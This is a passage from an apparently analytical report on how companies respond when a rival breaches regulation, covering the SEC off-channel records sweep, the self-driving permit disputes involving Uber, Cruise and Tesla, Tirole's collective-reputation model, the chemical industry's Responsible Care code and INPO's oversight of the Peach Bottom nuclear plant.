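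Dozens of banks accepted tighter controls on American accounts, which is reinforcement, but it took about seven years. Much of it was not an enforcement spillover like the one among paper mills, because the Swiss banks that signed mostly faced prosecution themselves by then. The figures also don't show that most Swiss banks had been compliant before UBS was caught. Far more applicants admitted a possible offence than proved a clean record, although banks with nothing to confess had less reason to apply.

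Each bank that wanted an agreement had to report the number and value of its American accounts in each of the three periods. These figures could distinguish banks that only kept old clients from banks that took in new ones after UBS's troubles became public.

### Had anyone on Wall Street been keeping the messages?

American brokers have to keep records of their business communications, partly so that investigators can read them. On 17 December 2021, the SEC announced a $125 million penalty against JPMorgan's securities business (*JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). From at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of those messages. The CFTC (2021) imposed a separate $75 million penalty the same day.

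The SEC said its findings had led it to open investigations at other financial firms, and it invited firms to report themselves. The sweep that followed lasted until January 2025. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 actions and more than $2 billion in penalties. An industry association quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025) puts the total at over $2.2 billion.

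The same habit probably developed at many firms as people began to use their phones for everything, and the SEC found it once it started looking. This is much more likely than JPMorgan having started a wave of misconduct, which the dates of the penalties alone might suggest. JPMorgan admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule did it too. Nothing in the settlement suggests that its staff copied a competitor or were copied by one.

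Most firms were probably not complying in the first place. When the SEC sued Arete, a wealth management firm, Arete argued that an industry-wide problem was evidence of an unclear rule, not of misconduct. In September 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from a case against Qatalyst, an investment bank that had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. They wrote that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance".

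But a hundred cases cannot establish how common the breach was, because the SEC supervises thousands of brokers and advisers and did not pick its targets at random. Many smaller firms may have had staff who rarely texted about business, or managers who enforced the ban. Still, the cases suggest that many of JPMorgan's competitors were no more compliant than it was, so the records do not show that its breach weakened or strengthened their compliance.

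Self-reporting seems to have reduced penalties. Qatalyst reported itself and paid no penalty. In the SEC's last group of settlements, in January 2025, penalties ranged from $600,000 to $12 million, and the firm that paid the least, PJT Partners, had also reported itself. These firms differed in size and in how badly they had broken the rule, so the discount for reporting is hard to estimate. Still, an offender that had seen JPMorgan pay $125 million had a good reason to report itself before the SEC contacted it.

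*SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, a Law360 article, argues that the sweep strengthened firms' efforts to keep records. That is plausible, but efforts are easier to observe than results. A firm can buy software and train its staff without knowing how many employees still text clients from their own phones.

### A rule that the regulator no longer likes

The firms also lobbied for a looser rule. In October 2025, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association asked the SEC to require records of messages with clients only when the messages dealt substantively with investments or securities advice. Such lobbying is easier when most of an industry has broken a rule, because its members can blame the rule.

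Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chairman, sympathized with them, saying of the sweep, "That's not how a regulator should have acted." Choe and Patrone reported that, as of March 2026, the SEC had brought no similar actions since January 2025. But it had not put a rule change on its agenda, and it had refused to undo earlier settlements, citing its interest in keeping them final. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, was still enforcing its own requirements and fined one firm $750,000 in January 2026.

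The SEC also kept pursuing its case against Arete, although it could have dropped the claim when it amended its complaint in April 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the claim. The judge rejected the idea that misconduct is excused "simply because it recurs". The judge also noted that even the dissenting commissioners wanted the rule modernised, which meant that it still applied.

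In 2026, courts will enforce the rule, but the regulator has largely stopped enforcing it on its own. A firm deciding whether to keep paying for compliance therefore probably faces a much lower chance of a fine than in 2022. If firms had kept records mainly because they feared the SEC, compliance should now be slipping, whether or not a competitor breaks the rule first.

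## What did other self-driving firms do when Uber, Cruise and Tesla clashed with regulators?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped Uber's San Francisco pilot a week after it launched on 14 December 2016, whereas regulators took years to penalise the banks. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, lost its driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after a crash that it had not fully described to the authorities. Tesla has sold rides in the Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi" since July 2025 without a robotaxi permit. The state has let it continue because a human still sits in the driver's seat.

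### Did anyone follow Uber to Arizona?

Fortune reported that when Uber launched its 16 cars, 20 other companies held California permits to test a total of 130 cars. Uber argued that its cars fell outside the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle because a driver and an engineer sat in the front seats. Anthony Levandowski, a vice president at Uber, compared the cars to those with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that thousands of people in the area were using without a permit.

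This argument mattered to the permit holders. The DMV's 2014 rules required a test driver in the car, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2018). If human supervision excluded a car from the definition, it would have excluded nearly every permitted test car too. The twenty companies could then have given up their permits and stopped sending accident reports to the state.

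The San Francisco police could not impound Uber's self-driving cars because the law was unclear, so the DMV revoked their registrations, although the cars had no mechanical faults. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* that Uber suspended the pilot after meeting with the DMV and the state attorney general's office. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit.

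Uber said it could not "in good conscience sign up for regulation for something we are not doing", according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2018). By March 2017 it had signed up, and the DMV had helped it with the application.

The number of companies with California permits rose from 20 in December 2016 to 54 by June 2018, so there was no general move to Arizona. One or two companies could still have left, and others could have kept their California permits while moving most of their driving elsewhere. But a company with cars in Arizona was not necessarily following Uber. Google had started testing around Phoenix earlier in 2016, before Uber's dispute with the DMV.

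The rising totals don't show that the DMV's action strengthened compliance either. Investors were investing heavily in self-driving cars, and most of the new permit holders would presumably have applied anyway. But the DMV did remove a reason to operate without a permit. Within a week, any rival unsure whether the state would enforce the requirement knew that it would, and could no longer safely copy Uber's reading of the law.

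### The penalty that shrank

Phil Ting, a San Francisco assemblyman, responded to Uber's pilot with a bill, AB 87. His office's announcement, Assemblymember Ting's office, quoted him as saying that nearly every company followed the law and that the state needed stronger tools against the reckless ones. The bill changed a great deal before it passed:

| Version of AB 87 | Main provisions |
|---|---|
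| As introduced | The DMV must revoke the registrations of unpermitted cars and may fine the company up to $25,000 per car per day. Police may impound the cars. The company may not apply for a testing permit for two years. |
| January 2018 | Companies testing cars without a driver must notify local authorities and give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. |
| Final, September 2018 | Police and parking officers may impound a car that is driving itself without a permit. |

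Under the first version, Uber's week in San Francisco could have cost it up to $2.8 million (16 cars × 7 days × $25,000). The two-year ban would have hurt Uber far more, since it actually got a permit within three months. R Street's *Self-driving car bill would authorize Cal DMV to do what's already done* objected that the DMV could already revoke registrations, and that a two-year ban meant "one strike and you are out" in such a fast-moving field.

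Assemblymember Ting's office (2018) described the January 2018 version as critical to public confidence. It soon became largely redundant because the DMV's rules on driverless testing, which took effect that April, required the same notices and police plans.

The Assembly approved the final version 80 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB87*. The law is mild in that police may not stop a car just to check for a permit, and the owner can recover an impounded car by showing a permit or swearing not to use the technology without one. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2018), the law took effect on 1 January 2019 and also covers companies that keep driving after they learn that the DMV has suspended or revoked their permit. Its main effect is to let police end a breach without waiting for the DMV.

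The permit holders do not seem to have pressed for penalties against a competitor that skipped the permit process, although they had an obvious interest in doing so. The Senate committee's June 2018 list of the bill's supporters consisted of a transit workers' union, the Teamsters, the state's police chiefs and the Automobile Club of Southern California. It included no self-driving developers, and the committee knew of no opponents. Companies may have lobbied in private. They may also have disliked a two-year ban that could one day apply to them.

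### After the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The company stopped testing in every city, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the crash. Uber did not renew its California permit.

California's rules were stricter than Arizona's and would have meant more reporting, but they might well not have prevented Uber's crash in Tempe. Uber also had a California permit by then, and it allowed the kind of testing Uber was doing in Tempe, on public roads with a human at the wheel.

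After the Uber crash, some rivals temporarily paused testing and others continued. Toyota suspended its automated tests on public roads in the United States, citing the effect of the crash on its test drivers. The chipmaker Nvidia also paused, and the start-up nuTonomy stopped testing in Boston at the city's request. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, kept testing, as did Cruise. Within a week, Waymo's chief executive said publicly that its cars would have coped with the situation, a rare case of a firm openly contrasting itself with a competitor in trouble.

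Such a pause is at most weak reinforcement, because a company that parks its cars for a few weeks and then resumes under the same procedures has not raised its standards. NuTonomy may also have paused because Boston asked it to, rather than because of Uber's crash. The pauses did not lead companies to abandon California, where 54 held testing permits three months after the crash.

California's rules for testing driverless cars and selling rides in them took effect on 2 April 2018, 15 days after Herzberg's death, but the crash did not prompt them. The DMV had adopted them earlier that year, before the crash, and on balance they loosened the old rules, which had not allowed tests without a driver. The new rules required developers to test first in controlled conditions, keep a two-way link to each driverless car and report collisions within ten days. They also barred companies from charging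 passengers during the testing phase. By late June, no company had obtained a permit to test driverless cars or to sell rides in them.

The federal government mostly relied on voluntary reporting. It invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but only 16 had done so by November 2019, when the National Transportation Safety Board reported on the Tempe crash. California alone had issued more than three times as many testing permits the year before. The board recommended making the assessments mandatory. Most developers evidently did not respond to a competitor's fatal crash by filing a self-assessment, although there is no sign that the crash made them less willing to file one.

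In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that made crash reporting compulsory for autonomous cars and for ordinary cars with driver assistance. For cars with driver assistance, companies must report crashes that involve a death, an injury treated in hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, according to comments that Tesla (2025) filed in November 2025. Uber's crash in Tempe can be only part of the reason for the order, which came more than three years later and applies well beyond test fleets.

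### Cruise loses its permits

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the DMV to drive and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC approved driverless services for both Waymo and Cruise.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first accounts to officials and the press left out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video, but the DMV disputed this. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

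The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Under the CPUC's rules, a DMV suspension also automatically suspends a company's authority to carry passengers (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country.

Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a settlement with the Justice Department. The total, about $2.1 million, was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing permits and trust hurt Cruise more than the fines did, as the race models would lead us to expect.

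Waymo benefited from Cruise's crash. In March 2024 the CPUC allowed Waymo to begin paid driverless service in Los Angeles and to expand south of San Francisco. The outcome in San Francisco resembled the version of the race model in which the surviving firm collects the prize. But the crash could easily have closed the market to every firm, because many city officials already wanted fewer robotaxis and the crash threatened the whole industry's reputation.

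It is harder to show that Waymo changed its conduct because of Cruise. In December 2023 Waymo published a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers over about 7 million driverless miles. It had published a similar study with the insurer Swiss Re that September, before the Cruise crash, so the December study may not have been an attempt to distance itself from Cruise. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, continued developing and testing its own vehicle.

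The clearer change was in the law. In November 2024 the CPUC adopted new reporting rules for autonomous passenger services. According to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, companies must now report every "stoppage event" and file detailed trip-level accounts of incidents, including those without a collision. Teslarati linked the decision to the previous autumn's crash, but also to the agency's long-running discussion of incident reporting. The crash probably sped up a reform the CPUC was already considering.

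Waymo complied with the new duties without much enthusiasm. Its quarterly reports include figures on stoppage events, which are stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Before the rule passed, Waymo objected that an expert would have to review each case to tell for certain whether the help had been necessary. It has since claimed confidentiality for the figures.

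A power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many Waymo cars waited at intersections for remote staff to confirm that they could go, and the requests overwhelmed the staff. In a filing the next month, Waymo (2026) disclosed 1,593 stoppages that day among the 829 cars that had driven in the affected area. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to fetch a car at most 63 times. Waymo said the disclosure was voluntary and set no precedent.

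Cruise's rivals have also had to say how a suspended company should get its permit back. Waymo wants the CPUC's staff to decide in most cases. Zoox wants the commissioners themselves to decide cases involving "systemic issues" that endanger passengers. San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted staff to be able to restore permits only for pilot services with a driver aboard, and never where a company had misled customers or the CPUC. Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision, issued in September 2026, is closer to Waymo's position. It would let staff restore a permit once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown that it had fixed the problem, though staff could refer difficult cases upwards.

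All developers benefit from easy reinstatement, since any of them might need it. So a careful company may favour strict enforcement against a rival but still oppose general rules that would bring harsher consequences for its own future mistakes.

### Tesla's robotaxi has a driver

Tesla was among the twenty companies with a testing permit in 2016. It still has only that entry-level permit, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. In 2025, for the sixth year in a row, it logged no autonomous test miles on California roads, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026). A company needs 50,000 such miles before it can apply to test without a driver. Permit holders together logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California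 Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026).

Tesla used a different kind of permit to enter the passenger business. In November 2024 it applied for a charter-party permit, the licence that limousine firms use, and the CPUC granted it for cars with human drivers, InsideEVs reported. As rumours of a robotaxi launch spread in July 2025, the CPUC stated that Tesla had neither applied for nor received approval to carry passengers in autonomous cars, "with or without a driver", according to *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, 2025). Tesla launched anyway, with a driver in every car using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it sells to the public.

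Engineers grade driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human takes over when prompted. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 up. Tesla has told the California Public Utilities Commission that all its passenger cars in the state operate at Level 2.

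This is close to what Uber argued in 2016, when Levandowski used Tesla as his example. The state rejected the argument from Uber but has accepted it from Tesla. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's chauffeur service therefore has none of the reporting duties that apply to Waymo and Zoox. The cases differ because Uber was testing a system meant to drive by itself, with staff aboard as a precaution, while Tesla uses a product that anyone can buy and that legally requires an attentive driver. The Senate committee had warned in 2018 that the line between Levels 2 and 3 might blur as cars improved.

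Tesla has not broken the permit rule as the regulator reads it. It is better described as a company that has declined to join a scheme its main competitors follow, while using a name that suggests it has joined.

The DMV did act against Tesla's advertising, accusing the company in November 2023 of misleading customers about what its driver-assistance features could do. Tesla later replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with one that mentions supervision. An administrative law judge held hearings in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November, and Tesla avoided a suspension of its licences by taking further corrective action, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The law on false advertising evidently works, but it took two years to get from accusation to proposed decision, whereas Uber's pilot had lasted a week.

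### Why rivals complained instead of copying

Waymo has not switched to supervised rides. A Level 2 service still has to pay a driver, so Waymo would be giving up its main advantage. Tesla was also taking little of its business. Tesla (2025) reported just over 40,000 rides in California between July and the end of October 2025, while Waymo was providing tens of thousands of driverless rides in the state every day. In the one-year calculation, matching Tesla would have recovered almost nothing and raised Waymo's costs, so Waymo's decision not to do so doesn't show that it was acting on principle.

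A developer that had not yet paid for years of testing would be more tempted to follow Tesla's approach. It could earn money from supervised rides straight away, gather data from them and put off the 50,000 test miles. If the approach spreads, it will probably spread among such newcomers.

Instead of copying Tesla, Waymo lobbied. The CPUC opened a new rulemaking in August 2025 whose scope includes driver-assistance systems, according to CPUC (2025), and the companies used it to argue about each other:

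| Proposal for Level 2 passenger services | Who proposed it | Tesla's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tell passengers in advance that the driver may use the system | Waymo | In favour |
| Obtain the passenger's consent before each trip | Waymo | Against: customers accept the terms when they sign up, and the driver should decide |
| Stop calling the service "robotaxi" or "self-driving" | Waymo; Uber asked for marketing rules in more general terms | Against: existing law already bans misleading advertising |
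| File the quarterly reports required of autonomous services with a driver | Waymo | Against: the data would be voluminous and of little value |

In 2016, Uber insisted that supervised cars were not autonomous to avoid needing a permit. By 2025, it was selling rides in other companies' robotaxis, and it asked the CPUC to protect passengers from misleading claims that supervised cars were autonomous. The two positions are consistent, and each suited Uber's business at the time.

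Other companies sided with Tesla on the main point. Lyft asked the CPUC to keep Level 2 cars outside its autonomous vehicle programmes, a request that Tesla (2026) noted and strongly agreed with. The carmakers' trade association supported allowing these cars in passenger service. Lyft's drivers already use them and most large carmakers sell them, so these companies were defending what they already did. Their support is not evidence that Tesla had led them to do anything new.

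Waymo's requests also served its own interests. All of its proposals for Level 2 would have put costs on Tesla and none on itself. In the same January filing, Waymo asked for lighter treatment of its own service. It opposed publishing the operating areas of pilot services and requiring a new 30-day attestation when a company changes its operating conditions, and it wanted permission to carry unaccompanied minors. Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla also opposed publishing operating areas. Baker's proposed decision would require publication despite their objections, but would not require the new attestation.

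Tesla returned the criticism. In February 2026 it told the CPUC that the December power cut that stranded Waymo's cars had not affected its own, which had completed every ride that day. This may well be true, since a human driver can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But nobody outside Tesla can easily check, because a Level 2 service doesn't have to report stoppages. Waymo had disclosed 1,593 of them, which gave its less regulated competitor a figure it could quote. The models leave out this disadvantage of complying. It gives a company like Waymo a motive either to disclose less or to demand that rivals disclose as much, and so far Waymo has done some of both.

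By August 2026, Waymo was publicly criticizing the idea of turning driver assistance into full self-driving, calling it a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as an attack on Tesla, although Waymo did not name the company.

The lobbying had not yet changed the law. Baker's proposed decision, issued a year after the rulemaking opened, covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports and operating areas, but not Level 2.

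The union SEIU, some of whose members drive for ride-hailing platforms, has asked the CPUC to fine Waymo and suspend its permit, alleging that the company harms the livelihoods of the union's members and poses safety risks, according to the CPUC. From July 2026, another new law lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to an autonomous vehicle. Critics quoted by Land Line complained that the law did not specify what happens to a company that receives one. Because rules like these apply to companies that hold autonomous permits, they widen the gap between Waymo's obligations and Tesla's.

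### Choosing a softer state

A company that dislikes one state's rule can legally move its cars to a state with a weaker one. If competitors follow, most of the industry's driving may end up under the weaker rule, and the stricter state may then relax its own to win the business back. Compliance figures would not show this erosion of standards, because every company would still be obeying the law wherever it operates.

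Uber's move in 2016 shows how quickly a firm can leave for a state with lighter rules. Uber loaded its cars onto trucks as soon as the California DMV had revoked their registrations, and Arizona's governor publicly welcomed them. But there is no obvious sign that other firms followed or that California loosened its rules in response. Uber came back for a California permit within three months, the number of permit holders more than doubled in the next year and a half, and the state kept requiring the permit. California has advantages that lighter rules elsewhere can't easily offset, including many engineers and some of the most valuable ride-hailing markets in the country.

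Tesla has taken advantage of its choice of states more systematically. It told the CPUC that it had run an autonomous service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, while its cars in California still had human drivers. Electrek (2025) reported that by November 2025 Tesla also had a permit to offer some version of the service in Arizona. In its October 2025 comments, Tesla warned that restrictions on Level 2 systems could drive investment to other markets. It also urged the CPUC to study the laws of 15 other states when writing rules for privately owned autonomous cars.

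California's rule has still affected Tesla within the state. Electrek (2026) reported in August 2026 that Tesla's Bay Area service still had a human in the driver's seat. But the rule has not made Tesla go through the state's testing programme, and Tesla's zero test miles are the best evidence of erosion in this case. They cannot be a reaction to a competitor's defection, though, because Tesla had stopped logging miles years before it launched the service.

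Waymo also operates in many places, but it does not treat them as a substitute for California. By May 2026 it served 11 cities with about 3,000 cars. It asked the CPUC in January 2026 to approve a larger California service and revised the request in May. The CPUC granted it on 14 August, 198 days after the first filing (CPUC, 2026). *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the approval covers more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and adds Sacramento and San Diego. Tesla's chauffeur service needs no approval of this kind, so Waymo faces delays as well as reporting requirements, but it evidently considers the California market worth the wait.

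A few days later, Nevada gave Tesla and Waymo permission under the same rules. Its transportation authority approved paid rides in fully autonomous cars in the county around Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla may operate up to 5,000 cars in the first 12 months, and Waymo and a third company, Aviari, up to 1,000 each. Evidently a state can require a permit and still attract these companies.

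A permit this large is also a poor guide to how much driving has moved. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had only 34 cars for its newly expanded Houston service area in October 2026. If Tesla fills its Nevada allowance while its California service still depends on paid drivers, California's lawmakers will face much more pressure to loosen their rules than they did from Uber's 16 cars.

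## Can an industry discipline its own defector?

California's other self-driving companies left it to the state to punish Uber and Cruise. Firms in some older industries have set up their own organizations to inspect members and pressure the worst ones. Unlike the people who punished free riders at a loss in laboratory games, companies usually want a return on such an expense, and here the return is a better reputation for the whole industry.

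### Why one firm's misconduct costs the others

Customers and regulators rarely know exactly how a firm behaves, so they judge it partly by what similar firms have done. Tirole (1996) made a first attempt to model this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. A group's reputation matters only if outsiders see only part of each member's conduct. They could ignore the group if they saw everything, and no member would have a reason to protect its own reputation if they saw nothing.

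The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), describes suppliers who deal with a new buyer in every period. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when they benefit from it. The buyer can offer a valuable job, which goes badly if the supplier cheats, or a less valuable but safer one. Buyers sometimes find out that a supplier has cheated before.

Suppose there are 40 honest suppliers, 20 dishonest ones and 40 opportunists, and that buyers recognise one cheat in five. Buyers offer the valuable job only to a supplier who will probably behave honestly. As long as the opportunists behave honestly, buyers recognise 4 of the 20 dishonest suppliers as cheats, and the other 96 suppliers appear to have clean records. Of those 96, 80 (83 percent) behave honestly. Buyers therefore offer the valuable job to suppliers with clean records, which gives the opportunists a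 reason to keep theirs clean.

Now suppose cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period and all the opportunists cheat. This damages their records, which gives them less reason to be honest later, so they keep cheating. Only 40 of the 88 suppliers who still look clean, or 45 percent, are honest, so buyers stop offering anyone the valuable job. A newcomer who has never cheated looks just like a cheat whom nobody has caught. Honesty therefore earns newcomers little, so opportunists who arrive now cheat too, and buyers stay suspicious even after the original cheats have left. In Tirole's example, a brief crackdown doesn't restore trust, because buyers need to see several honest periods before they change their minds. Tirole did not show that reputations always fall faster than they recover.

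If this is roughly right, compliant firms should act against a defector early, because once the public distrusts the whole industry, compliance is worth less to each of them. In another variant of the model, the group punishes its own members. A car buyer doesn't know which worker did a bad job, but the manufacturer may know and can fire that worker. Similarly, competitors sometimes know much more than the public about who is cutting corners, as Barclays' staff did about other banks' LIBOR figures.

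In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett extended the idea from workers in a firm to firms in an industry. According to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, the three described reputation as a commons, a shared resource like a fishery that any user can damage. Outsiders may also penalise every firm because they can't tell the firms apart. For example, the American government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't work out which of them had contributed to the dumps.

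The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 shows how much one firm's misconduct can damage competitors that might have expected to win some of its customers. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered the value American buyers placed on other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. Buyers seem to have grouped carmakers by country, so a Japanese or American manufacturer would have had much less reason to help discipline Volkswagen.

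### A code without penalties

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied how the disaster changed the effect of later, much smaller accidents on other chemical firms. They followed the share prices of 735 firms for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal.

An average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent in the five years after it. Across the whole period, an average accident of its own lowered a firm's share price by about 1.4 percent, so in those five years a competitor's accident hurt a firm nearly as much as its own typically did.

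The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code every member had to adopt. Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s.

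King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how little the code could force companies to do. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for instance, but could choose by how much and could count using less office paper as a reduction. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had expelled no one for this. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' voluntary safety pledges also lack sanctions.

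King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each of 3,606 plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. About 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996.

The members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and their relative performance then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, mostly because few firms joined or left during those years. The study is good evidence that the code did not speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which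 would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. After 1990 the non-members improved faster than before, while the members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that public pressure may have shifted to the non-members. Membership in the programme may have been a "smoke screen" that made it harder to tell good firms from bad ones.

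The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. When it matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. The smaller estimate seems more reliable, because the first method also produced a fall of 5.75 for process accidents and code violations alone, which should be only part of the total. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

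The code may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution because an explosion makes the news and hurts every firm in the industry, while routine emissions attract much less attention. Members would then have had a stronger reason to press each other about accidents.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that the average effect of an accident on other firms became negligible after the programme began, because accidents at members' plants did less harm to other firms. They think members reassured outsiders by opening their plants to visitors and sharing information quickly after an accident. Firms outside the programme benefited as much as members did, without paying for it. Another weakness, according to King and Lenox, is that a trade association can improve its members' reputation without making them pollute less,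 whereas fishermen can save a fishery only by catching fewer fish.

### What changed when outsiders checked?

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the companies verified their claims. In 2002 a Responsible Care official told The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a new management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The programme had also added mandatory security rules with outside verification. From 2005, members needed third-party certification.

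King had argued for such checks in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, where he wrote that clear and impartial evaluation seemed necessary for an effective programme. He also cited a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to reform Responsible Care.

The reform had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the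 same years.

Perhaps members had already made the easy improvements. But an auditor can also confirm that a company has a proper management system without anyone penalising the company for poor results. Inspection probably needs to be backed by some means of enforcement, as the nuclear industry's experience suggests.

### The institute and the sleeping operators

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark Barnett and King quote from Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants and reports the results to the companies' chief executives.

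The plants that worried INPO included Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric operated. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described these events in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's inspectors had found in December 1984 that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later they gave the plant their lowest grade, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but found management defensive.

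In October 1986 INPO raised the grade slightly, to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) explains that NRC investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping or leaving the control area unattended. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to Philadelphia Electric's managers, without success.

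More than two years of INPO warnings did not fix the plant's problems, and INPO inspectors gave it a better grade shortly before the worst misconduct came to light. INPO had more influence after the shutdown, when it pressed the company to replace managers as well as operators.

In April 1987, at the chief executive's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without a proper review by the panel. Later that month, Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the regulator, but any improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not changed. INPO was therefore asking for more than Pate expected the government to require.

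INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned it to the lowest grade. It examined the company's head office in October, with executives from two other utilities as advisers. When the team presented its findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to show INPO the material from its internal investigation of the sleeping operators. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave in. The interviews contained reports that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep, that operators had played video games there, and that a crew had thrown out a quality inspector and laughed about it. The company had described the problems to INPO and the panel as less serious than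 this.

Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that the company had removed operators and plant managers but apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible. Moving the same executives into new positions would not, he argued, change how they ran the plant. He wanted every director to receive the letter and offered to meet the full board. He also asked the company to give it to three sets of outsiders:

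- its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited;
- the other companies that owned part of Peach Bottom, all of them INPO members;
- the chairman and senior managers of the NRC.

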